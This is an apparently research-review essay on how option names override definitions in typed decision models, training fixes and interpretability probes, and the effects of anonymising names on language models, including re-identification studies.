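Sun and Xu (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the names of two options in 1,200 workflow decisions, such as whether an invoice matches the purchase order. They first tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model with public weights. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, Laya chose a different definition in 76.9% of cases. When the names were 0 and 1, swapping them changed only 6.5% of its choices. Swapping random strings such as "xg6a6" also had little effect, so the meaning of the names caused most of the changes.

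Laya also gave high probabilities to wrong answers. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well its probabilities ranked the cases, fell from 0.94 to 0.23, where 0.5 is chance. In another question, Laya had to find the number a short program computes, which was 0. With the original names, it gave the right definition a probability of 50.4%. After the names moved by one place, the definition "The exact integer result is -17" had the name "0", and Laya chose that option.

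Jev showed a smaller effect. Swapping "yes" and "no" changed 32.5% of its choices, while swapping neutral names changed about 2%. Asking the same question twice changed at most 1.3%.

The paper's original subtitle attributes the failure to "a constrained decision head", the part of the model that turns the network's vectors into scores for the options. A later version says "typed decision models" instead. Laya puts a marker token before each option and computes the score from the vector at that marker. Open-Jev, another public model, averages the vectors of all the tokens in the option, so a one-word name should have little effect on the score when the definition is long. The table shows how often swapping the names changed each model's choice in a larger set of 1,800 decisions.

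| Names exchanged | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| no / yes | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| false / true | 60.9% | 47.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 8.1% | 26.0% |

The first row fits the explanation well, the others less well. Open-Jev was nearly as sensitive as Laya to "false" and "true", and more sensitive to A and B. The two models also have different underlying networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

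Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, argue that the cause is the input format. Laya's input includes each option's name and definition, as in "billing: invoices, payments and refunds". VON, a similar public model, takes only the definition as input and uses the name to report the answer. The researchers removed the names from Laya's input and added them to VON's, without changing either model's weights. The table gives accuracy on three public classification tasks with 833 questions in total.

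| Model | Usual names | Letters | Names of the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| Laya, names removed from the input | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON, names added to the input | 85.7% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

Once the names are removed, the three versions of a question become the same input, so Laya's answers couldn't depend on the names. The result for VON is more informative. VON doesn't normally receive the name of an option that has a definition, yet its answers followed the names as soon as they were included. Its accuracy with the usual names stayed the same, so the new format alone doesn't explain the result.

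The effect also appears in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model without a decision head. Azizi and colleagues tested it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the names of the options. They used PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets in which only the definitions state the rule. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised Qwen's accuracy from 78.9% to 90.9% and Laya's from 74.2% to 89.3%. The original names didn't contradict the definitions in any of these questions, so even a fitting name can distract a model from the definition. Telling Laya to ignore the names raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

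The two explanations are partly compatible. A name can influence a model only if it is in the input, but how the model scores options may affect how strong that influence is. The evidence for the input format is much better because Azizi and colleagues changed only the format.

However, removing the names lowered Laya's accuracy on the classification tasks by about four points, because names such as "positive" and "negative" are good evidence there. VON also falls to 51.0% when a user supplies names without definitions, while Laya reaches 85.6%. It would therefore be better to train a model to prefer the definition but use the name when no definition is given.

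### Neutral copies and contradictory copies

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026) tried to do this with Laya, using 951 questions with four sets of options: three company departments, twelve topics, five kinds of hardware failure and three sentiments. One language model wrote and labelled the texts, and a second agreed with 94 to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. The results therefore come from synthetic data and a single architecture. The inputs were also short, averaging 101 tokens, so the findings may not carry over to long documents or complicated definitions.

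In ordinary fine-tuning, Laya learned from 2,818 examples with the original names. In other versions, the researchers added copies of some examples with the names changed. Neutral copies used letters, numbers or random three-letter strings as names. Contradictory copies put each name on the wrong definition, as in the billing example. A mixed version included all four kinds of copy, made from 30% of the multiple-choice examples.

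The main conflict test moved every name to the next option's definition. A second test, possible only for the topics and hardware failures, randomly assigned the names to wrong definitions. The table shows how often each model followed the name in these tests, and its accuracy on ordinary questions and on questions without definitions.

| Training | Ordinary questions right | Follows the name, shifted | Follows the name, random | Right without definitions |
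|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 69.9% | 52.7% | 55.1% | 69.6% |
| Original names only | 86.4% | 58.8% | 67.8% | 83.8% |
| With neutral copies | 85.7% | 51.6% | 61.8% | 83.9% |
| With contradictory copies | 88.0% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 80.7% |
| With all four kinds | 87.5% | 10.9% | 2.6% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning with the original names made the model more accurate, but when an option's name contradicted its definition, the model followed the name 58.8% of the time. Training on copies with neutral names lowered this rate to 51.6%. That may not be an improvement, because the rate varied between 47.8% and 58.8% when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the original names using other random seeds.

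Contradictory copies reduced the rate to 6.8%, far outside that range. The model is unlikely to have memorised the particular wrong pairings in the copies, such as "billing" with the definition of technical problems, because it followed the name even less often when the wrong pairings were random.

The model could also still use names. With every definition deleted, it answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, and the model trained on all four kinds of copy answered 83.0% correctly. Both models had learned to give the definition priority when there was one.

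Testing only on ordinary questions would have revealed almost none of this, since accuracy on them ranges only from 85.7% to 88.0% after fine-tuning. Either the names or the definitions alone are almost enough to choose the right option. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a fine-tuned version of Laya choosing among twelve options scored 91.9% with only the names and 91.5% with only the definitions.

### Why neutral names need not teach a model to ignore names

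A simplified model shows why the two kinds of copy have such different effects. Suppose that an option's score is

s = an + bd,

where n is 1 if the name fits the text and 0 if it doesn't, d is the same for the definition, and a and b are the weights that the network gives to each. With two options, a common measure of the training error is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

where m is the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one. The table shows what happens for a network that starts with a = 4 and b = 3, so that the name counts for more.

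| Training example | m | Value of m | Error | Effect on a | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | a + b | 7 | 0.001 | Raises it slightly | Raises it slightly |
| Neutral names | b | 3 | 0.049 | None | Raises it |
| Names on the wrong definitions | b − a | −1 | 1.313 | Lowers it | Raises it |

With neutral names, a doesn't appear in the error, so training doesn't change it. These examples can only raise b, and they raise it very little once the network answers them correctly, even if b is still smaller than a. The network may then read definitions correctly but still follow the name when the two conflict. With contradictory names, the network can reduce the error only by making b larger than a.

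The measurements on Laya fit this account. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was already right on 85.3% of the questions when letters replaced the names, so it had little to learn from neutral copies. In the conflict test, it chose the right definition only 33.1% of the time, so contradictory copies would have produced large errors. Laya's scores are not a simple sum like this, and its training uses a different measure of error, but the same reasoning should apply.

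Masking stops a rule based on names from reducing the training error on the masked examples, but the rule still works on any examples that keep their names. The usual argument for masking assumes that the rule no longer reduces the error at all. Even if every example had neutral names, a network that had already learned to use names might not unlearn it, because training would not directly change a. Laya already followed the name in 52.7% of conflicts before this fine-tuning.

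Contradictory copies don't necessarily make names useless as a cue. The original examples remain in the training data, so the name still points to the right answer most of the time, although only the definition always does. In some of the relation-extraction experiments, replacing names with other real ones also had a larger effect than masking them, but those replacements were random and didn't always point to a wrong answer.

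If a user renames the options to A and B when using the trained model, the misleading name is no longer in the input, and the model can answer from the definitions whatever the value of a. This is why neutral names helped a lot on PolicyBench but only a little in Khan and colleagues' training.

### Option sets that were not in the training data

A model might learn only that "billing" is unreliable, not that definitions take priority in general. To test this, Khan and colleagues trained two more models without any examples about hardware failures or sentiment. One trained on original names only, and the other also trained on copies of all four kinds. The researchers did not run this test with contradictory copies alone. The table shows how often each model followed the shifted names.

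| Option sets | Original names only | With all four kinds of copy |
|---|---|---|
| In training (departments, topics) | 53.7% | 9.2% |
| New (hardware failures, sentiment) | 68.2% | 27.3% |

On new option sets, the model trained with copies still followed the name in more than a quarter of conflicts, about three times as often as on familiar sets. The names in the new sets also seem to influence models more, since the model trained on original names followed them more often there too. Training with copies lowered the rate by 44.5 points on the familiar sets and 40.9 points on the new ones, or by 83% and 60% of the original rates.

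Much of the lesson therefore carried over, though some of it may have been tied to particular names. With only two new sets and one pair of models, it is hard to tell how far it would carry over to other options. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) found that varying the wording of labels in training helped a different decision model with unfamiliar words, but not with abbreviations or codes.

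### Blocking the path from a name to the decision

Khan and colleagues also looked inside the network to find out whether training had stopped it from reading the names. Laya's encoder has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The marker in front of each option gradually collects, through attention, the information the model needs to score that option. The researchers could block a path, such as the one from a name to its marker, by setting the attention along it to zero.

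They did this in layers 14 to 17 for 320 questions, 80 from each option set. The table shows how often the models followed a shifted name. The rates without blocking differ slightly from those above because the smaller sets have more weight in this sample.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Names blocked | Definitions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 54.1% | 28.1% | 63.4% |
| Original names only | 66.9% | 16.2% | 86.2% |
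| With all four kinds of copy | 11.2% | 4.7% | 55.9% |

For the model trained on original names, blocking the names removed most of the shortcut and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' paths to the question, the other options or the text had little effect in any group of four layers.

A marker doesn't need to read the text directly, probably because the tokens of the names and definitions have already collected information from the text in earlier layers. When a marker reads "billing", it can also read how well "billing" fits the customer's message.

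The model trained with copies normally followed the name in 11.2% of conflicts, but the rate rose to 55.9% when its markers had no access to the definitions in these four layers. The model trained the same way but without two of the option sets showed a similar rise, from 15.9% to 58.1%. Information from the names was therefore still reaching the markers after training, but the definitions normally outweighed it. In the simplified model, b had become larger than a, but a had not fallen to zero.

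Khan and colleagues conclude that training added a stronger competing influence and that the model still reads names. The claim that it still reads names is well supported, but the influence of names may also have weakened. With the definitions blocked in all 28 layers, the model trained with copies followed the name in 68.8% of conflicts, compared with 88.1% for the model trained on original names. Blocking also puts the network into states that never occurred in training, so exact comparisons between models are risky.

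Another experiment shows when the markers read the names. The researchers ran each question with its original names and with shifted ones, then copied some of the vectors from the first run into the second. They measured how much of the right answer's lead this restored:

restoration = (lead after copying − lead with shifted names) / (lead with original names − lead with shifted names).

The table gives the results for the model trained on original names, using questions about departments and topics.

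| Vectors copied | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the markers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| At the names | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Correcting the markers too early has no effect because they later pick up information from the wrong names, and correcting the names too late has little effect because the markers have already picked it up. These findings agree with the blocking experiment and make it less likely that its result is a side effect of blocking.

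These experiments also bear on the dispute about the decision head. Khan and colleagues replaced parts of the model trained on original names with the same parts from the model trained with copies, then tested the result on hardware failures and sentiment. Replacing the head and the part that computes the scores left the rate of following names at 75.0%. Replacing either half of the encoder lowered it to about 35%, and replacing everything lowered it to 14.4%. In Laya, then, the improvement came from changes spread across many layers of the encoder.

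Blocking the names also reduces the shortcut without any training. On all 951 questions, it lowered the rate for the model trained on original names from 58.8% to 14.5%. But when definitions were absent, blocking the names reduced that model's accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, while the model trained with copies kept 83.0%. Training with contradictions removed about as much of the shortcut and preserved much more of the useful information in names.

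### A few attention heads or many

In an earlier study, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found a shortcut that was easier to locate. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into some of the positive reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. Inserting names into only 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to make the model rely on them. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when they contained the name of the actor from the negative reviews.

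The researchers replaced the actor's name with a random one and tracked which parts of the network changed the answer. Early layers retrieved information about the name, and a few attention heads in the late layers used it to push the answer towards one label. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, with almost no effect on reviews that kept their original actors.

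Khan and colleagues found no comparable heads in Laya. Switching off a single head lowered the rate of following names by at most 8.8 points. Switching off the ten most important heads lowered it from 75.0% to 66.9% on hardware failures and sentiment, and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by about three points. A head's attention to the names didn't predict its contribution to the shortcut.

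The difference may come from the kind of name. The actors' names were an artificial cue that GPT-2 learned from a few dozen reviews. Laya learned the meanings of words such as "billing" and "positive" from far more text, and those meanings usually help it find the right answer, so many parts of the network may use them. The two networks also differ in design, and neither study tested both kinds of cue in the same network.

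Eshuijs and colleagues' results also suggest that a few contradictory training examples may not stop a model from relying on a name. In one version, each actor appeared in about 0.1% of the training reviews, and a fifth of those reviews had the opposite label. The misleading name still lowered accuracy by four points.

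## Language models trained or prompted on anonymised text

Fine-tuning with neutral names did little to stop Laya from following option names, because Laya had already learned what those names mean. One way to avoid this is to hide names from the start of training. Models that Cohen and colleagues trained this way answered questions about a supplied text better than ordinary models did. Ordinary models usually do worse when the text in their prompt is anonymised than when it keeps the names. The contrast suggests that a model has to learn to use placeholders, but the two kinds of experiment also differ in other ways.

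### Pretraining without names

Cohen and colleagues trained language models in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same design, settings and amount of text, but one was trained on the original text and the other on an anonymised copy. In the copy, placeholders such as PERSON184 replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products, events and other entities. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but could get a different one in the next. Dates, amounts and other numbers stayed in because a reader may need them to understand the text. The anonymising software found only about 87% of the names, but Cohen and colleagues think the ones it missed were mostly rare and would carry little of the knowledge they wanted to remove.

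The models were small and were trained on little text by current standards, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on the training questions for each test. The models trained on anonymised text also received anonymised questions and passages during fine-tuning and testing, and a program then restored the original names in their answers.

The table gives results for a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA tests knowledge of simple facts, such as where a person was born. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google. For the last three rows, both models received the same five passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia.

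| Test | Supplied with the question | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Nothing | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD | Nothing | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| LAMA | Relevant text | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD | Relevant text | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | Retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | Retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER | Retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The anonymised model could answer almost nothing in a closed-book test, where it had no text to consult. When given a text, it did better on every test. It also declined to answer more often, on 19% of the Natural Questions compared with 11%.

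### Better use of evidence or an easier choice

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model that can't use its memory learns to rely on the evidence it receives. But the test was also different for the anonymised models, because their questions, passages and answers all contained placeholders.

A model given the passage "PERSON1 painted WORK1, and PERSON2 later owned it" and the question "Who painted WORK1?" can tell from "who" and the placeholders that the answer is PERSON1 or PERSON2, so even a guess between them is right half the time. The model has to write only one token, and the program replaces PERSON1 with the correctly spelled "Leonardo da Vinci". An ordinary model has to work out which strings are people's names and then write the right one in full. Five Wikipedia passages contain many more candidates, but the placeholders help in the same way.

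Placeholders can also help with fact-checking, as one of the paper's examples shows. The claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. According to the evidence, Leonardo DiCaprio played Jack Dawson and was born in Los Angeles. The ordinary model answered that there was not enough information. In the anonymised version, the claim ends with "was born in GPE861" (GPE stands for cities, states and countries), and the evidence contains "PERSON442 was born in GPE861". The anonymised model correctly accepted the claim, but it could have done so by matching "born in GPE861" in the two texts, without identifying who played Jack.

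Earlier research gives good reason to suspect such an effect. On news questions, Wang, Onishi and colleagues got the same gain from tagging the candidates as from masking the names. According to *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), choosing the answer that was most frequent in training scores 38.8% on WikiHop, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Masking prevents this by giving each answer a different placeholder in every question. But *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) points out that the placeholders also give every mention of an entity an unambiguous form. This leaves the model less work to do in identifying entities.

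Cohen and colleagues also trained models on text altered in other ways to test whether any change to the training text would have the same effect.

| Training text | Natural Questions, retrieved passages | FEVER, retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 77.1 |
| Random tokens masked | 36.9 | 78.0 |
| Whole phrases hidden, for the model to fill in | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Names replaced with random names of the same type | 38.1 | 79.2 |
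| Consistent placeholders | 44.9 | 81.4 |

The paper labels all these models as trained on 10 billion tokens, but the first and last FEVER scores match the scores it reports elsewhere for models trained on 2.5 billion, so the table may include results from two sets of models.

These controls make it unlikely that the gain comes from noise in the training text. They don't show whether the anonymised models use evidence better or have an easier choice to make, because the paper describes placeholders in the test only for those models. The control with replaced names comes closest, since it also breaks the link between a name and the facts about that person. But it's unclear whether a person mentioned several times in a document got the same new name each time. If not, the replacement also removed the information about which mentions refer to the same person.

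A second set of experiments varied how much of the masking a model received. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and their scores are averages over several tests.

| Training | Questions with supplied text | Common sense | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 43.1 | 55.6 | 34.1 |
| Half of the detected names masked | 44.5 | 55.9 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters masked | 47.3 | 58.4 | 9.0 |
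| All masked | 48.1 | 60.8 | 2.9 |
| Original text first, then masked text | 46.8 | 58.9 | 28.5 |

The model in the last row kept most of its knowledge, losing only 5.6 of the 31.2 points that separate the original from the fully masked model in the closed-book test. Yet with supplied text, it gained 3.7 of the 5.0 points between them. Forgetting facts therefore doesn't seem necessary for most of the improvement, which may come from practice with placeholders. However, the model also had extra training, and there is no comparison with one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

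This row also makes the closed-book results harder to interpret. The usual procedure masks the test questions too, and no model could tell where PERSON74 was born, however many facts it had stored. But a score of 28.5 would hardly be possible without seeing the names, so the researchers must have handled at least this model differently, and the paper doesn't explain how. The fall from 27.3 to 2.1 on LAMA may therefore partly reflect unanswerable questions, although a model that has rarely read a name also can't know much about the person or thing it refers to.

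Neither explanation accounts for the gains in common sense. One question is how to show someone that you agree with them. It contains no names, so both models receive the same words, and it comes with no evidence to consult. Perhaps a small model that doesn't have to memorise names can learn more about everything else from the same amount of text. That would fit another result in the paper, where the anonymised model needed 1.4 billion tokens to match the contextual question answering of an ordinary model trained on 2.5 billion.

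Some evidence favours Cohen and colleagues' interpretation. When they supplied complete evidence, an anonymised model scored 92.0 and an ordinary one 91.2. When they added irrelevant or misleading sentences, the anonymised model's score fell to 82.6 and the ordinary model's to 78.5. If the anonymised model did better only because it faced an easier choice, it would probably also have had a clearer lead with complete evidence, although scores above 90 leave little room for one.

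They also tested an anonymised model on text with its names restored.

| Test | Placeholders | Names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 93.8 | 89.6 | −4.2 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 79.9 | −1.7 |
| StrategyQA | 61.4 | 60.4 | −1.0 |
| HaluBench | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.2 | 70.5 | +1.3 |

The FEVER result is encouraging. In the main experiments with supplied evidence, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 and its anonymised counterpart scored 93.9. If the 89.6 comes from the same anonymised model, that model kept more than half of its advantage when the names were restored. However, the paper doesn't identify the model, and the CommonsenseQA score is over 20 points higher than that of any anonymised model in the main results.

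More importantly, a model can pass all five of these tests by choosing a label or one of a few given options, but Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which show the largest gains from retrieval, often require it to find a name in a passage and write it out. Two further experiments would settle much of the question. One would fine-tune and test an ordinary model on anonymised questions, so that both models had the same choice. The other would test the anonymised model on Natural Questions with all names left in.

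### Ordinary models that receive placeholders

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* tested five models from 2024 on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. The researchers replaced each name with a consistent placeholder such as LOC-1, and restored the names in the answers before scoring them. None of the models had been trained on these placeholders.

The table shows scores before and after masking, on a scale from 0 to 1. RGB contains questions about several retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. The TruthfulQA questions are about common misconceptions, the MedQA questions are about medicine, and the MuSR questions are about long stories that require several steps of reasoning. The last row is the average over all eleven benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

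| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B | Teuken 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.53 → 0.31 |
| MedQA | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| MuSR | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.51 |
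| All eleven | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

Qwen and GPT-4o mini had the highest averages and lost the most, about 7 points each, while Teuken lost 2.3. Relative to their original averages, all five models lost between 8% and 11%, so there is little sign that the stronger ones depend more on specific names, as the paper suggests. A simpler explanation for their larger point losses is that their scores had more room to fall. Teuken scored zero on one benchmark even with the names, so masking couldn't lower that score.

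RGB accounts for more than half of every model's total loss. This is surprising at first, because the documents should contain the answers and the placeholders show who is who. Cohen and colleagues' anonymised models gained on questions of this kind. Placeholders evidently don't make the choice easier for an ordinary model. The missing control with an ordinary model would show whether they do after some fine-tuning.

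Errors in the masking may explain part of the collapse. The software found a little over 91% of the names. If a question and a document mention the same person, and the software detects each mention independently, the chance that it masks one and misses the other is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 16%. The model then has no way to match them. An RGB question comes with about 35 different entities, so many matches could be lost this way. MuSR has nearly as many mentions but only about nine different entities, and its stories are invented, so the model has no outside knowledge of the names. Still, 16% is much too low to explain a loss of 48 points.

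Masking also removed evidence the model needed. In one question, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model has to say which currency gained value. With both amounts replaced by placeholders, the text no longer showed which one had, and the model answered wrongly. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by leaving numbers in the text.

In another, less clear example, a model correctly answered that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun in a solar eclipse. After masking, that option read "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2", and the model instead chose one in which LOC-1 casts its shadow on LOC-2. A reader who knows how an eclipse works could still have chosen the correct option, because it was the only one in which the Moon blocks anything. The model knew the fact but couldn't apply it to placeholders, although the paper treats such questions as impossible to answer without the names.

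On TruthfulQA, by contrast, most models scored higher after masking. The researchers suggest that names call up popular but false associations, so hiding them removes a shortcut to the wrong answer. This is plausible for Llama, Teuken and Qwen, which gained between 5 and 8 points. Gemma's gain of one point could easily be chance, and GPT-4o mini lost a point, although the paper describes all five models as holding steady or improving. A model might also score higher because placeholders change the wording of the answer options. Comparing the individual false answers before and after masking would show whether popular misconceptions became less common.

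Small differences in these scores deserve some caution. In one printed MedQA example, the model received full marks for choosing A after masking, although the right answer is C. In another, a model chose D both times but got credit only when it left out the option's text.

*Redakto* (2026) presents a tool for anonymising text before it reaches a language model. It reports that in most cases the anonymised texts were not much less useful than the originals.

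### Redaction against consistent placeholders

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* also compared ways of hiding names, using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, the results were as follows:

| Method | "London" becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | London | 0.73 |
| Consistent placeholders | LOC-1 | 0.70 |
| Type tags | CITY | 0.58 |
| Redaction | REDACTED | 0.52 |

(The paper's main results give 0.70 for the original text, so the small loss from consistent placeholders may not be real.)

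If two suspects in a detective story are both called "REDACTED", no one can tell which one is the murderer. The program also can't restore the original name from "REDACTED", so it may have marked some correct answers wrong. Random strings such as "Xj92Lp" and partial masks such as "Lo\*\*\*\*" avoid both problems. Scores with them were about the same as with consistent placeholders or slightly lower, except for a large drop on RGB with partial masks. Telling the model that its input was anonymised made no consistent difference.

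Redaction can work well when the task doesn't depend on who is who. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In one story, Alejandro finds an injured bird and feeds it; in a second, Jelani does the same; in a third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Of 14 models, 13 gave the two stories about Alejandro more similar vectors than the two about feeding the bird.

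The researchers wrote ten such sets of texts, which form a conflict test because matching by names always gives a different answer from matching by meaning. The larger of two OpenAI models had an area under the ROC curve of 0.21, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually matched texts by their names. The area rose to 1.00 when the researchers deleted all names. It was also 1.00 when all three texts in a set had the same names, which confirms that differences in names had caused the errors.

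The ten sets were written to expose a weakness, so they don't measure how much it matters in practice. Deletion helped less on a more ordinary task, predicting how people had rated 1,600 summaries. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.245 to 0.327 for the model that gained most, but only from 0.366 to 0.382 for the OpenAI model, and it fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for a Voyage AI model. Deletion also removes information about who did what to whom, so it doesn't suit tasks that depend on relations.

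Another option is to replace names with realistic ones. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that this preserved meaning better than placeholders did across 1,123 queries, with BERTScores of 94.85% and 81.59%. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two texts, and a surname resembles another surname more than a tag does. It doesn't measure whether a model's answers were still correct.

### Recognising people without their names

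All these methods assume that a model can't tell who a placeholder stands for. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested this assumption with 822 artificial interviews about people's work. They based each interview on public information about a real person, so they knew who it was about, and removed all personal names. They then asked language models to identify the speaker, in most cases with access to web search.

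The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Even without search, three models with public weights identified 15 to 28% of the speakers, using only what they had learned in training. Masking names therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from recalling facts stored in its weights, since a description can lead it to the same facts.

Wen and Li then chose 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the speaker, and changed the text in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 set-ups.

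| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Remaining names masked by standard software | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying phrases removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Even with names masked, at least one set-up identified the speaker in 85.3% of these interviews. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job title together with a project and a time period. Removing such phrases worked much better than masking names, but they have to be found first. Wen and Li trained a small model to find them, using records of searches that had correctly identified speakers. False details worked about as well as removal, though some models treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

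These rates probably overstate the risk for most people. The sample of 143 excluded anyone no model had identified. Everyone in it had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and the program that wrote the interviews was instructed to hint at identifying details instead of stating them. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) in 1,250 real anonymised interviews. The higher figures may be more accurate for famous people and companies, which appear most often in language models' training data.

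### Recognising companies and losing evidence

Like the designers of reading tests, financial researchers mask names to stop models from answering with memorised facts. If a model's training data covers what happened to a company's shares in 2024, its forecast for that year may be recalled from that data. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) was an early attempt to avoid this by replacing the company names in headlines.

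Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured how well masking hides a company's identity. They removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies. They then gave typed decision models 400 masked examples and asked which of four companies of similar size in the same industry each was about. The commercial models chose the right company in 62 to 74% of cases, and Laya was right in 32%. A guess based only on how often each company is in the news would be right in 28%. Models therefore differ greatly in how well they can identify a masked company.

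A model may recognise a company without remembering its share price. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the names, the model that was best at recognising companies predicted share prices no better than before. Laya's forecasts, like those of the commercial models, tracked the overnight price change but not the change after the market opened. Both results suggest that recall contributed little to these forecasts, though neither tests memory directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites a more direct test by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a model for past values of economic variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and masking didn't prevent this.

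How much masking hides also depends on what information remains. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) replaced the stock symbols and dates in a simulated trading task. Attackers recovered a symbol together with its date in at most 1.5% of attempts. Recovering both is harder than picking one company from four, and the remaining clues, such as a company's industry and how much its stock price fluctuates, fit many firms, whereas a news story about a drug approval may fit only one.

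Masking can remove useful evidence from a text without hiding which company it is about. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced names, dates and numbers with consistent placeholders in transcripts of companies' calls with investors about their results. GPT-4o mini could still name 66.88% of the companies. A stronger procedure lowered the rate to 9.04%. It masks the text, checks whether a model can identify the company, paraphrases the text if it can, and repeats this up to three times.

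The researchers then had GPT-4o mini estimate how likely each company's credit rating was to be lowered within a year. They used only calls made after the model's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the outcomes. With the original text, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1 percentage point higher probability of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with the stronger procedure.

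The two anonymised versions were therefore about equally uninformative, even though the model could name the company seven times as often in one of them. Being able to identify a company when asked doesn't seem to restore the information that masking removed. When Wu and colleagues left one kind of detail visible at a time, numbers or the names of companies and people helped more than places did, but no single kind made up the whole loss.

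They also had the model quote the passage behind each of ten judgements about a company's credit risk. Passages that masking had removed, or that the model no longer chose, accounted for about 41% of the loss. The other 59% came from passages that the model quoted in both versions but judged differently. For instance, a plan to lay off 10,000 employees may be a sign of trouble at a struggling retailer but of careful management at a profitable technology company, and masking the name and the number makes the two announcements identical.
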